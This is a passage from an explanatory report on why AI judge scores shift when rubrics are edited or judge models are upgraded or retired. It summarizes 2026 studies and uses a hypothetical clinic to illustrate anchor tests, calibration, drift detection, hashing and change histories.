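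Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens, and a judge that gives every output zero may simply have had a faulty prompt. Still, the edit to the judge's prompt moved the mean score further than a real decline in the outputs did elsewhere in the paper. When Zhu made the format instructions to the models being tested less explicit, their mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 across 48 outputs. Zhu advises teams to pin the version of the judge's prompt and never to pool scores from different versions.

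Smaller edits can matter too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners have to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The student's place goes to the output being graded, and each version of the judge's prompt acts as a question. The chance that an output gets a score of at least k is

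P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the output, which is the same for every version of the prompt. β_k is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α measures how sharply the judge separates good outputs from bad. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, so an edit that makes the judge stricter raises β_k, and one that makes it less discriminating lowers α.

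The researchers made three trivial changes to each prompt: typos in a few words, extra line breaks, and synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. For each version, they calculated how much the estimated quality varied among outputs with the same score. They divided the standard deviation of that figure across versions by its mean and treated a result below 0.10 as consistent. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a result of 0.05 when judging the relevance of news summaries. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a result of 0.92 when judging whether summaries were factually consistent. None of the seven judges stayed below 0.10 on every criterion. The measure doesn't convert into a number of changed verdicts, so a clinic couldn't use it to calculate a shift in its pass rate.

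More detailed definitions often made judges steadier. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a chat reply sounded, the figure fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a longer definition, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. But for "understandability", the figure rose from 0.16 to 0.22.

Choi and colleagues deliberately left out larger edits. In their view, rewriting whole sentences or reordering the items of a rubric creates a new measurement instrument, which needs its own reliability test. They take this from earlier research on prompts and don't test it themselves. Other experiments give it some support:

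- *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared an original rubric with a reordered and a paraphrased version of it. Scores tended to shift more for grading methods that relied directly on the rubric's text, and less where the rubric was short and simple.
- *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems, reports the effect of changing the prompt or the format of the answer. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, AUC, a measure of how well scores separate good results from bad, moved by about 0.04. GPT-5 and Gemini became materially worse.
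- In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversing the numbering of the levels never brought agreement above the noise level in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

Turning the checklist into a paragraph changed almost nothing on the security task but moved the pass rate by 34 points on RAGTruth. Nobody could have told from the two texts which result to expect. It is therefore sensible to treat a restructured prompt as a new instrument by default and retest it, even though some retests will find no difference.

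### When the meaning changes and the verdict doesn't

Verdicts can also move too little when a criterion changes, as Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, with responses by two small open models, Gemma and LLaMA. A third model rewrote one criterion per response to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded each response under both versions. If it followed the criteria, its verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the LLaMA responses.

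In most of the other cases, the judge marked the response as violating both the criterion and its reverse. This happened in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the LLaMA pairs. The flips that did occur partly cancelled out, so reversing every criterion changed the overall pass rate by only about 8 points for Gemma and 18 for LLaMA, which a director who saw only the pass rate might have mistaken for normal monthly variation.

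The judge may be correct in some of these double failures. If a criterion says "advises urgent care" and its reverse says "advises against urgent care", a reply that never mentions urgent care meets neither, and a good judge should answer No to both. Checking by hand that each pair has opposite meanings doesn't rule out such cases. They are very unlikely to explain four-fifths of the Gemma pairs, but they mean 16.8% may understate how well the judge followed the criteria.

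The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same and the response changed. The researchers had a model write one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. In 493 such pairs, the judge gave the expected verdicts in 37.7% and reversed them in 17.8%. Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity doesn't explain their findings, but they tested only one judge, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. A stronger judge might do much better.

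### Why the two results can both hold

Asgari and colleagues conclude that the judge largely follows the rubric, while Bagaria and colleagues conclude that it often fails to. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different judges they used. The Claude models in the security task were far newer and more capable than Qwen2.5-7B. Under the hand-written checks, they passed nearly all correct reports and caught every flaw, which a judge that answered No by habit could not have done.

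The tasks also differed. A security report of a few sentences either mentions the payroll folder or doesn't, and the judge can check it against an inventory. It is often less clear whether a reply in a long medical conversation meets a physician's criterion.

The edits also differed in kind. The generated security checks named new things that a judge can search a report for, such as a recommendation. A reversed criterion keeps the same subject and most of the same words, so the judge has to notice a change to a word such as "advises" or "avoids". The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* had the same weakness, so the problem is probably not limited to one small model. But nobody has yet tested both kinds of edit with the same judge on the same outputs, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

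The clinic's lead physician can't reliably tell how verdicts will change by comparing two versions of a rubric line by line. Suppose a developer adds "and recommends a follow-up appointment" to the first check. The addition is short and looks harmless, but it could fail most good replies if they seldom recommend a follow-up. Suppose another developer changes the second check from "free of any wrong dose" to "free of any dose". The physician would see at once that the new check forbids all dosing advice, but a weak judge might still pass replies that give a correct dose. To see how an edit affects the judge's verdicts, she needs to compare the old and new verdicts on the same replies.

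She also needs to see the individual verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of whether judges give the same answer when a question is reworded, notes that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on single items. If an edit switches 30 of the clinic's 1,000 replies from pass to fail and 30 others from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same, but some of the new passes could be replies that leave out the warning about bleeding.

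## When the rubric stays and the judge model changes

The clinic's verdicts can also change when nobody edits the rubric, because two judge models may interpret the same words differently. Under the third check, a reply must name the warning signs that need urgent care. One model might pass a reply that says "go to hospital if you notice bleeding", while its successor might pass only replies that mention vomiting blood and black stools. Replacing the first model with the second would then make the check stricter, even though its text is the same.

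*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports an experiment that contradicts many teams' assumption that newer judges are stricter. It also distinguishes three ways in which a new judge's scores can differ from the old one's, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Shifted scale, changed order, lost resolution

The paper describes a judge as a function that turns an output into a score:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

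Here x is the output and v is the version of the judge. The list z(x) contains assessments of separate qualities, such as accuracy or completeness, and w_v is the weight the judge gives to each. The constant b_v makes the judge generally lenient or harsh. The function g_v converts the total into a point on the scoring scale, with higher totals getting higher scores.

Suppose the clinic's judge gave scores out of 5 instead of Yes and No, with a pass threshold of 4. Reply A earns 5 for accuracy and 2 for its warnings, and reply B earns 3 and 5. The old judge weights accuracy at 0.7 and warnings at 0.3, so A scores 4.1 and passes, while B scores 3.6 and fails. A new judge could change this in three ways:

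- **Shifted scale.** The new judge adds 0.5 to everything, so the scores become 4.6 and 4.1 and both replies pass. Their order is intact, and the clinic can restore the old verdicts by raising the threshold to 4.5.
- **Changed order.** The new judge weights accuracy at 0.4 and warnings at 0.6. A now scores 3.2 and fails, while B scores 4.2 and passes. The pass rate is still one in two, although both verdicts have flipped. No conversion table can turn old scores into new ones, because two replies with the same old score may get different new scores.
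- **Lost resolution.** The new judge's scale has become so flat that both replies get a 4. The scores no longer contain any information to convert.

Nobody can observe the weights or the separate assessments directly, so the experiment could show which kind of change had occurred, but not which quality a new judge had started to weight more heavily. The experiment used only numerical scores, but a judge that answers Yes or No can presumably fail in similar ways, for example by answering Yes to almost everything.

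### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

The researchers used 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had scored soundness and identified defects. They set aside 48 as anchors, of which 12 were clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, graded the proposals using the same prompt. The model files were frozen, so no provider could alter a judge during the study. The researchers also preregistered the study, fixing their plans in advance.

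| Model pair | Change in average score | Separation of clean and flawed anchors | Tied pairs of proposals | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, could be zero | 1.00 → 3.92 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 86% | 59% |

The changes and separations are in standard deviations. Turnover is the share of the old judge's top 30% that the new judge would not have selected.

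Qwen's change was mostly a shift in scale. The new version was consistently more lenient, and it was also better at distinguishing clean proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's average score changed little, but there were larger shifts in opposite directions within it. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest, so a single correction for strictness can't fix both. The new Gemma was still probably the better judge, since its scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than those of the other five models (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35). An upgrade can therefore improve a judge and still make its new scores not comparable with its old ones.

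The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores no longer distinguished most proposals from one another. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's lists did. It failed only at turning its assessments into scores. Someone checking a few of its comments would have missed the problem, and the change in the average score would have looked like a slight increase in leniency.

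Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in Mistral's scores, but changing the temperature did not. When the same model graded 48 pieces of code, its scores didn't collapse, and the most common one made up only 31% of the total. The failure thus came from a particular combination of model, prompt and subject. A clinic couldn't assume that a model that grades code well would also grade medical replies well.

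Some of the turnover was noise. When the old Mistral graded the same proposals twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. The researchers estimate that replacing the model added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. For Mistral, that implies a total of about 34%, well below the 59% in the table. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but ties are a likely cause. If nearly every proposal has the same score, the top 30% depends largely on how the software orders equal scores. The 93% is better evidence of Mistral's failure than the 59%.

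The new judges might have graded differently because they knew more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on 128 proposals. The notes narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Another model wrote the notes, which mentioned few of the defects that reviewers had found in the proposals, so expert notes might narrow the gap more.

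### An anchor test before the switch

The researchers propose a test of about 200 calls, which a team runs before a new judge grades anything that matters. Both versions repeatedly grade a fixed set of anchors from the team's own field, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The team then asks three questions in this order:

1. Does the new judge still distinguish between outputs? If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or if the separation between good and flawed anchors is below 0.30, the team withholds the new judge.
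2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the two versions' rankings agree with each other less than each version's rankings agree with its own on a second run, the team rescores the outputs with the new judge or keeps the old one.
3. Has only the scale moved? If more than 10% of the anchors end up on the other side of the pass threshold, the team calibrates, using the anchors to work out how old scores convert into new ones.

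The first question has to come first because calibrating a judge that always gives the same score accomplishes nothing.

The researchers then tested their thresholds on two pairs of commercial models they hadn't used to choose them. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations and moved 12.5% of the anchors across the threshold, so the rule required calibration. On 220 further proposals, the two models disagreed on 33% of the pass verdicts, and calibration reduced this to 19%. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro was more lenient than its V4 Flash by 0.42 standard deviations, and the rule again required calibration. The researchers didn't check that result on a larger set.

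These trials applied the thresholds for the first and third questions, but not the second. The omission matters because on all four pairs tested for repeat noise, including the GPT pair, rankings agreed less between versions than between repeat runs of either version. A team that followed the three questions strictly would have withheld the new Mistral at the first question. For the other three pairs, it would have rescored or kept the old judge, and so never reached calibration. The clinic would do better to decide based on how it uses the scores. Calibration may be enough to keep a monthly pass rate comparable, but it isn't enough for choosing which replies a physician reads, because it can't correct changes in how the replies rank.

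The thresholds are provisional. The researchers set them by convention and formally recorded them only after seeing some of the data. Five model pairs are too few to show how often each kind of change occurs, and nearly all the grading concerned research proposals.

Anchors can also give the wrong size for a change. The estimated shift was nearly three times too large for Gemma (0.30 instead of 0.11) and too small for the GPT pair (0.45 instead of 0.73). In the researchers' resampling tests, about 24 anchors were enough to classify a healthy judge, provided the set deliberately included both good and flawed examples. The researchers advise grading a larger sample if a result falls close to a threshold.

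### Five version changes in essay grading

Exam boards have long had to deal with human examiners who differ in how severely they mark the same essay. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the boards' methods to AI judges. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model graded every essay three times with the same rubric. The twelve included five pairs, each made up of an older and a newer model from the same company.

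| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. Claude Sonnet's scoring became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next.

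Sunkavalli had preregistered the hypothesis that updates would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with human scores. But agreement, measured with weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. A team that regularly compares its judge with human grades therefore has some chance of noticing an update.

Whether a team notices the change depends on which statistic it tracks. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Shifting every essay's score equally doesn't affect correlation, so a team that tracked only correlation would have seen a small improvement while the average score dropped by 133 points. The clinic's director would be even less able to notice the change, because the director sees a pass rate and no human grades.

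The changes are easy to detect by regrading fixed outputs. In Sunkavalli's simulations, a team graded the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge model and compared the scores essay by essay. This detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of comparisons. Twenty essays are enough because differences in their quality cancel out when both versions grade the same ones.

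Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Even with the smallest variation that Sunkavalli found between essays, a standard deviation of 47 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points (47/√20), so a true change of 19 points is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the same change is about four standard errors from zero. A Yes or No carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so the clinic would probably need more than 100 anchors to detect a change of similar importance.

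Calibration fixed the average but not the individual grades. If a school regraded an unchanged group of students after the switch to Sonnet 4.6, their results would seem to fall by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed this false decline, usually to within 13 points. But even after calibration, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16% when the pass mark was 600.

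Sunkavalli accessed all twelve models through one hosting service, Amazon Bedrock, so some of the changes may come from the software that runs the models rather than the models themselves. This makes little difference to a clinic that uses a hosted judge, since either cause changes its scores. Sunkavalli also added the tests of regrading and calibration after preregistering the plan.

### Blaming the judge or the product during live monitoring

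The clinic knows to regrade its anchors when it plans a switch, but not when a provider replaces the model behind an undated name. Li's method covers this case because it continually regrades human-labelled anchors.

The method treats each regraded anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. Before monitoring starts, the team calculates the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call this q₀, and call the gap on the i-th regraded anchor g_i. The running winnings after n anchors are

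W_n = (1 + λ₁(q₀ − g₁)) × … × (1 + λ_n(q₀ − g_n))

where λ_i is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. The winnings start at 1. While the judge stays the same, the gap averages q₀, so each factor averages 1 and the bets gain nothing in the long run. If the judge becomes harsher, its scores fall relative to the human labels, g_i tends to be smaller than q₀, and the winnings grow. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, detects a more lenient judge.

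If nothing has changed, the chance that the winnings ever reach 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, has no such limit on false alarms. With five qualities to grade and two directions for each, there are ten series of bets, so setting the alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

Similar bets on the product's own scores raise an alarm when quality seems to fall. If only that alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off, it attributes the change to the judge. A harsher judge lowers the product's scores too, so the product alarm may go off first even when the judge is responsible. The method therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window, before attributing the change to the product.

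Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with assistant replies and in 50 of 60 with summaries, and it never attributed the change to the product. This last result was partly guaranteed, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

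The stricter prompt, which did lower the product's scores, was a harder test. On the assistant replies, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, 18 with a window of 150, and 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the errors fell from 5 to none. A longer window makes the attribution more accurate but delays the answer when the product really is at fault.

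In streams where nothing changed, the anchor alarm gave false alarms in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, while the repeated significance test gave them in at least two-thirds.

On the assistant replies, the method needed a median of 498 new items to detect the change of model. At 1,000 replies a month, the clinic would rely on the new judge for about two weeks before the alarm. The method also pools all anchors, so it could miss a judge that had changed only on questions about medicines. And if the physicians' standard has changed since they labelled the anchors, a correctly updated judge will appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

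### Pinned models and their retirement dates

Pinning prevents an unannounced replacement, but only until the provider retires the pinned version. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 retired on 30 November 2026, which gave anyone who pinned it about fourteen months. Claude Opus 4.5 follows on 22 January 2027. Anthropic promises only that the newer Opus 5.5 won't retire before 22 September 2027.

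Retiring a model also limits which results people can check later. Each of Sunkavalli's three Claude comparisons involves Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, so nobody can repeat them through Anthropic's own service after 22 January. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, but Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 there partway through the study. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. OpenAI also retires models, after emailing affected customers.

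A provider may withdraw settings as well. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes the setting returns an error. A clinic that had set the temperature to 0 to make verdicts more repeatable would lose that option when it moved to that version.

The clinic could avoid retirement dates by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would have to maintain those computers and find an open model that grades medical replies well enough. If it uses a hosted judge, the 60-day notice period may be its last chance to run the old and new models side by side. During that time, it can grade the anchors several times with both models and save every verdict. After the old model is retired, the clinic can compare the two only on outputs the old one has already graded.

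## What a change history must record

Suppose that in June a patient complains about advice in a reply she received on 9 April. The clinic's lead physician finds that the AI judge passed the reply. The clinic has since revised the rubric twice and replaced the judge model, so running the judge again would only show how the June version grades the reply. To find out why it passed in April, the physician needs the reply and the patient's record as they stood that day, the judge's answer to each check, and the judge configuration that produced those answers. If the provider has retired the April model, the physician can't rerun the April judge and has to rely on its saved answers.

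### What goes into an entry

The change history should let her find the right configuration from the score alone. Say the clinic tightened its third check at the start of April, because the judge had been passing replies that named the wrong warning signs. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Judge configuration | A complete copy of the rubric, prompt, examples, aggregation rule, dated model name and settings, plus the filter that selects replies for grading |
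| Difference from version 1 | Check 3 now ends "that need urgent care, given this patient's medicines and conditions" |
| Author and approver | A developer wrote it, and the lead physician accepted it on 27 March |
| Reason | The judge passed a reply to a patient on warfarin that listed signs of a stroke but not of bleeding |
| Date of effect | 1 April |
| Anchor set, version 1 | 49 of 50 good replies passed, 28 of 50 flawed replies caught |
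| Anchor set, version 2 | 48 of 50 good replies passed, 43 of 50 flawed replies caught |
| Stamp | "v2" on every score that this configuration produces |

The entry needs a complete copy of the configuration because the text that reaches a model can be hard to work out afterwards. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied the instructions that coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code, send to their models. They installed 1,886 releases of five agents and captured the first request from each release. This was more reliable than reading the source code, since default settings and outside software can affect which text an agent sends. In the latest release of Anthropic's Claude Code, the system prompt (the general instructions at the top) made up 13% of the request, and tool descriptions made up most of the rest. An evaluation platform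 may also add text, so the clinic should save a sample request exactly as the model receives it.

The reason should identify the problem that prompted the edit. In the earlier example, the developer gave "too many replies failing" as the reason for weakening the same check, which doesn't help a later reader decide whether those replies deserved to fail. The reason for version 2 describes a reply that the reader can look up.

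The clinic also has to record the anchor results when it makes the change, because they may be impossible to produce later. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) examined 101 open-source projects with documented prompt changes to see whether the changes had the effects developers intended. They could run tests in only 7, because the others lacked suitable test cases or example inputs.

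Each score needs its version stamp even when the entry gives a date of effect, because dates don't always show which rubric produced a score. If the clinic regrades March's replies in April, each reply will have two scores, and the reply's date won't show which judge gave which. A grading job that starts late on 31 March may also finish on 1 April with the old rubric still loaded.

### Hashes and the RULERS experiments

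People assign version numbers, so two different rubrics can end up with the same one. A hash avoids this because software computes it from the rubric's text. A SHA-256 hash, a common kind, is 64 characters long, and the chance that two different texts share one is so small that engineers ignore it.

If the clinic stores a hash with each score, the physician can compute the hash of the archived version 2 when she checks it in June and compare it with the stored hash. If they match, the file is the one the judge used in April. If they differ, she knows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters, because an extra space changes the hash just as a deleted check does. She needs the complete copies to find the difference.

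The clinic must also choose what to hash. If the judge's prompt includes today's date, the hash of the full request will change every day. Paixão and colleagues had this problem when they compared releases, so they first replaced the date and four other such values with placeholders. But if a configuration file contains an undated model name, its hash will stay the same when the provider replaces the model behind that name.

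*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes hashing in a method for grading essays and summaries. A language model converts the written rubric into a fixed "bundle" containing the qualities to grade, a checklist and rules about evidence. Software then hashes the bundle, and the judge must use it unchanged for every essay.

For each item on the checklist, the judge answers 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). It also quotes passages as evidence, and a program checks that each quotation occurs in the essay. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score. On a scale of 1 to 6, for example, answers that average 60% of the maximum give a 4. If the judge supplies too few valid quotations, the program caps the score. Finally, a calibration step learned from 200 human-scored examples makes the spread of scores resemble that of human scores.

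The researchers removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured its agreement with human scores by weighted kappa.

| Version of the method | School essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Without checking quotations | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
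| Without calibration | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Locking added between 0.02 and 0.04, far less than calibration did. For summaries, the gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.03 that a later version of the paper gives for the complete method, so it could be chance. "Without the locked rubric" means that the judge interpreted the original rubric afresh for each essay, so the comparison measures the benefit of a fixed checklist. The hash doesn't contribute to even the clearer gains, because computing it can't change how a model reads the text. The experiments didn't test whether the hash would expose a secret edit to a bundle. It would, because changing a text changes its hash, but only if somebody compares the hashes.

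The bundle also leaves out two parts of the judge configuration, the judge model and the calibration, so someone could replace the calibration, which had the largest effect of the three, without changing the bundle's hash. Hong and colleagues warn that a calibration learned with one version of a rubric may not suit another. A clinic that adopted this method would need to hash the calibration too, and record the model's dated name.

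It would also have to archive the bundle itself. In the later version of the paper, the researchers converted each rubric three times and got 20 checklist items every time, but the mix of items varied. For summaries, the number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A clinic that kept only the written rubric might be unable to recreate the checklist its judge had used.

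### The same edit in three products

Evaluation platforms differ in how they handle edits to a judge. Suppose the developer weakens the third check to "names at least one warning sign" and nobody has approved the edit.

MLflow is an open-source platform for building and testing AI applications. According to MLflow's *Registering and Versioning Scorers*, a team registers a judge under a name, which creates version 1. Registering the same name again creates version 2, so the developer's edit would leave the old wording intact. But any program that loads the judge without specifying a version gets the latest one, so it would apply the weaker check on its next run. A program that pins version 1 would be unaffected. MLflow recommends pinning for work that must stay reproducible, but the team has to choose it. Anyone with the right access can delete a single version or the whole history, and the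 clinic could then no longer look up the deleted criteria there.

In the example in MLflow's guide, the second version of a judge adds "accurate, and complete" to the instructions and also replaces Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the scores then moved, nobody could tell from the two versions which change was responsible. The clinic could avoid this by registering each change as a separate version. MLflow's versioning also excludes judges written as program code, so a team that keeps its aggregation rule in code needs a separate history for it.

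Langfuse also keeps old versions that teams can inspect, but the rules that apply its evaluators to incoming data "always use the latest version", according to Wochinger. The weaker check would take effect in live grading without anyone choosing to adopt it, and the clinic couldn't pin the rule to the previous version. The clinic could avoid this by creating a new evaluator for each revision and switching the rule to it after approval.

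A change to the rule itself may be harder to trace. Wochinger lists a way to retrieve earlier versions of an evaluator but none for earlier versions of a rule. If somebody narrowed the rule's filter so that it skipped replies about medicines, the clinic might be unable to compare the new filter with the old one unless it had kept its own copy.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, would block the edit. Enabling an evaluation of live traffic locks every custom evaluator it uses, so that nobody can modify or delete them, according to AWS's *Create online evaluation*. A developer who wants different criteria has to clone the evaluator and change the clone. This keeps the old and new criteria in separate evaluators, which makes them harder to confuse.

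The lock holds only while an enabled evaluation uses the evaluator, so the developer could apparently pause the evaluation, edit the check and resume. According to AWS's *update_evaluator* reference page, the developer can change an unlocked evaluator's instructions, rating scale, model and settings. The service returns the time of the update but no version number. The evaluator would keep the same identifier, so the clinic would need its own copy of the old wording. If an evaluator runs a customer's own program, its configuration contains only the program's address, so the lock may not prevent somebody from rewriting the program.

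AgentCore's lock doesn't cover which replies are scored either, because AWS puts the filters and sampling percentage in the evaluation, not the evaluator. None of these designs prevents a provider from replacing the model behind an undated name, or shows that the physicians' standard has changed. The clinic should check whether each score records the version of the judge that produced it, whichever product it uses. Neither MLflow's guide nor Wochinger's announcement covers this.

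### Separating the assistant from the rubric

If the clinic has kept its replies and both versions of the judge, it can work out how much of a change in the pass rate came from the rubric. Suppose it grades a sample of 200 replies each month. Version 1 passed 82% of the March sample, and version 2 passed 74% of the April sample. The medical director sees the 8-point fall on her dashboard and suspects that the assistant caused it.

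The clinic now grades March's replies with version 2 and April's with version 1, which adds 400 gradings:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect of the new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| March replies | 82% | 71% | −11 points |
| April replies | 85% | 74% | −11 points |
| Change from March to April | +3 points | +3 points | |

The two months in each column were scored with the same rubric, so the difference between them comes from the replies. Across each row the replies are the same, and the difference comes from the rubric. Changes in the assistant's replies raised the score by 3 points and the stricter rubric lowered it by 11, for a net fall of 8.

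The clinic can be surer of the 11-point drop than of the 3-point gain. The drop was measured by grading the same replies under both rubrics, and its standard error is only about 2 points if the stricter check turns passes into fails and never the reverse. The gain has a standard error of nearly 4 points and compares different patients' questions from different months, so April's questions may also have been easier. The director can conclude that the new rubric lowered the pass rate, but she would need more replies to conclude that the assistant had improved.

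The anchor results help explain the 11 points. Version 2 failed 15 more of the 50 flawed anchors than version 1 did, but only one more of the 50 good ones. Most of the replies that passed under version 1 and fail under version 2 are therefore probably flawed.

The split is this clean only because changing the rubric had the same effect in both months. Suppose the developers had spent March improving how the assistant matches warning signs to a patient's medicines, which version 2 tests for and version 1 barely does. April's replies might then pass 85% of the time under version 1 and 79% under version 2, with the March figures unchanged. The dashboard would show a fall from 82% to 79%.

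The clinic could now explain the fall of 3 points in two ways. Under version 1, the assistant gained 3 points, and the new rubric then took 6 away from April's replies. Under version 2, the assistant gained 8 points, after the new rubric had taken 11 away from March's. Both add up to −3. The gap between the two accounts is the interaction:

(79 − 71) − (85 − 82) = 5 points

These 5 points depend on both changes together, so assigning them to either one alone would be arbitrary. The clinic could average the two accounts and credit the assistant with 5.5 points, but that is only a convention. Reporting all four pass rates is more informative, and the clinic can then choose the column that suits its question. If the physicians now consider version 2 the right standard, the 8-point gain is the better measure of the assistant's progress. With only 200 replies a month, though, the 5-point interaction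 is less than two standard errors from zero and could be due to chance.

A clinic that regraded only March's replies to save money would get the second account and wouldn't know the first existed. It may have to do this if the provider retires version 1's model at the end of March.

### How often developers give a reason

Developers have often changed prompts without explaining why. Tafreshipour and colleagues analysed 1,262 prompt changes made in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Of the 931 commit messages they examined (the notes developers attach when they save a change), 204, or 21.9%, mentioned a change to a prompt. But 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts", and only 62, less than 7% of all the messages, gave any specifics. The researchers used a language model to find the 204, and it may have missed some. Developers may also have explained changes elsewhere, such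 as in pull requests.

Those figures date from the early years of applications built on language models. Paixão and colleagues report more recent figures, which are higher. They traced changes in the instructions of four open-source coding agents to 440 pull requests and 56 commits made outside any pull request. Developers gave some reason for 90% of these 496 changes, but they gave a reason for the new instructions themselves in only 48%. In the other 42%, they explained only an accompanying change to the program, such as a new feature.

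The two studies don't establish that documentation has improved, because Paixão and colleagues counted explanations in pull requests, review comments and linked issues as well as in commit messages, and studied four widely used products. Both studies also concern prompts that tell a model how to do a task, and teams may document rubrics for AI judges better or worse than these prompts.

In the newer study, developers gave no reason for 38% of the changes they made outside pull requests, compared with 7% of those they made inside them. Teams may use pull requests mainly for changes they already intend to explain, so requiring pull requests wouldn't necessarily make unexplained changes as rare. Still, a pull request gives the author a place to write a reason and gives colleagues a chance to ask for one.

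Commit messages alone may not record enough about a change. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), a review of research on how developers use these messages to fix faults, concludes that they often lack necessary information and don't always convey the intent of a change. The clinic could add a separate, required field for the reason behind each change.

Missing reasons also make it harder to remove old criteria. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) followed 247,694 instructions to coding agents across 1,867 software projects. Maintainers almost never removed one, and the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. The paper gives "imperfect recall" as the root cause. A rubric could grow in the same way, and every extra check can wrongly fail some good replies. A physician can judge whether a check is still needed if its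 entry describes the reply that prompted it. Otherwise, keeping the check will usually seem safer than deleting it.

### Records that nobody reads

The clearest figures on change histories that go unread come from clinical trials. Before a trial starts, its researchers are supposed to name its primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment, in a public registry. Otherwise they could wait for the data and then pick whichever outcome made the treatment look best. Researchers can update a registry entry, but some registries keep every earlier version.

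Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, retrieved these histories for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres and compared a random sample of 292 trials with their published results. In 161 trials (55%), the primary outcome had changed after the trial began. Only 2 of those 161 publications reported the change.

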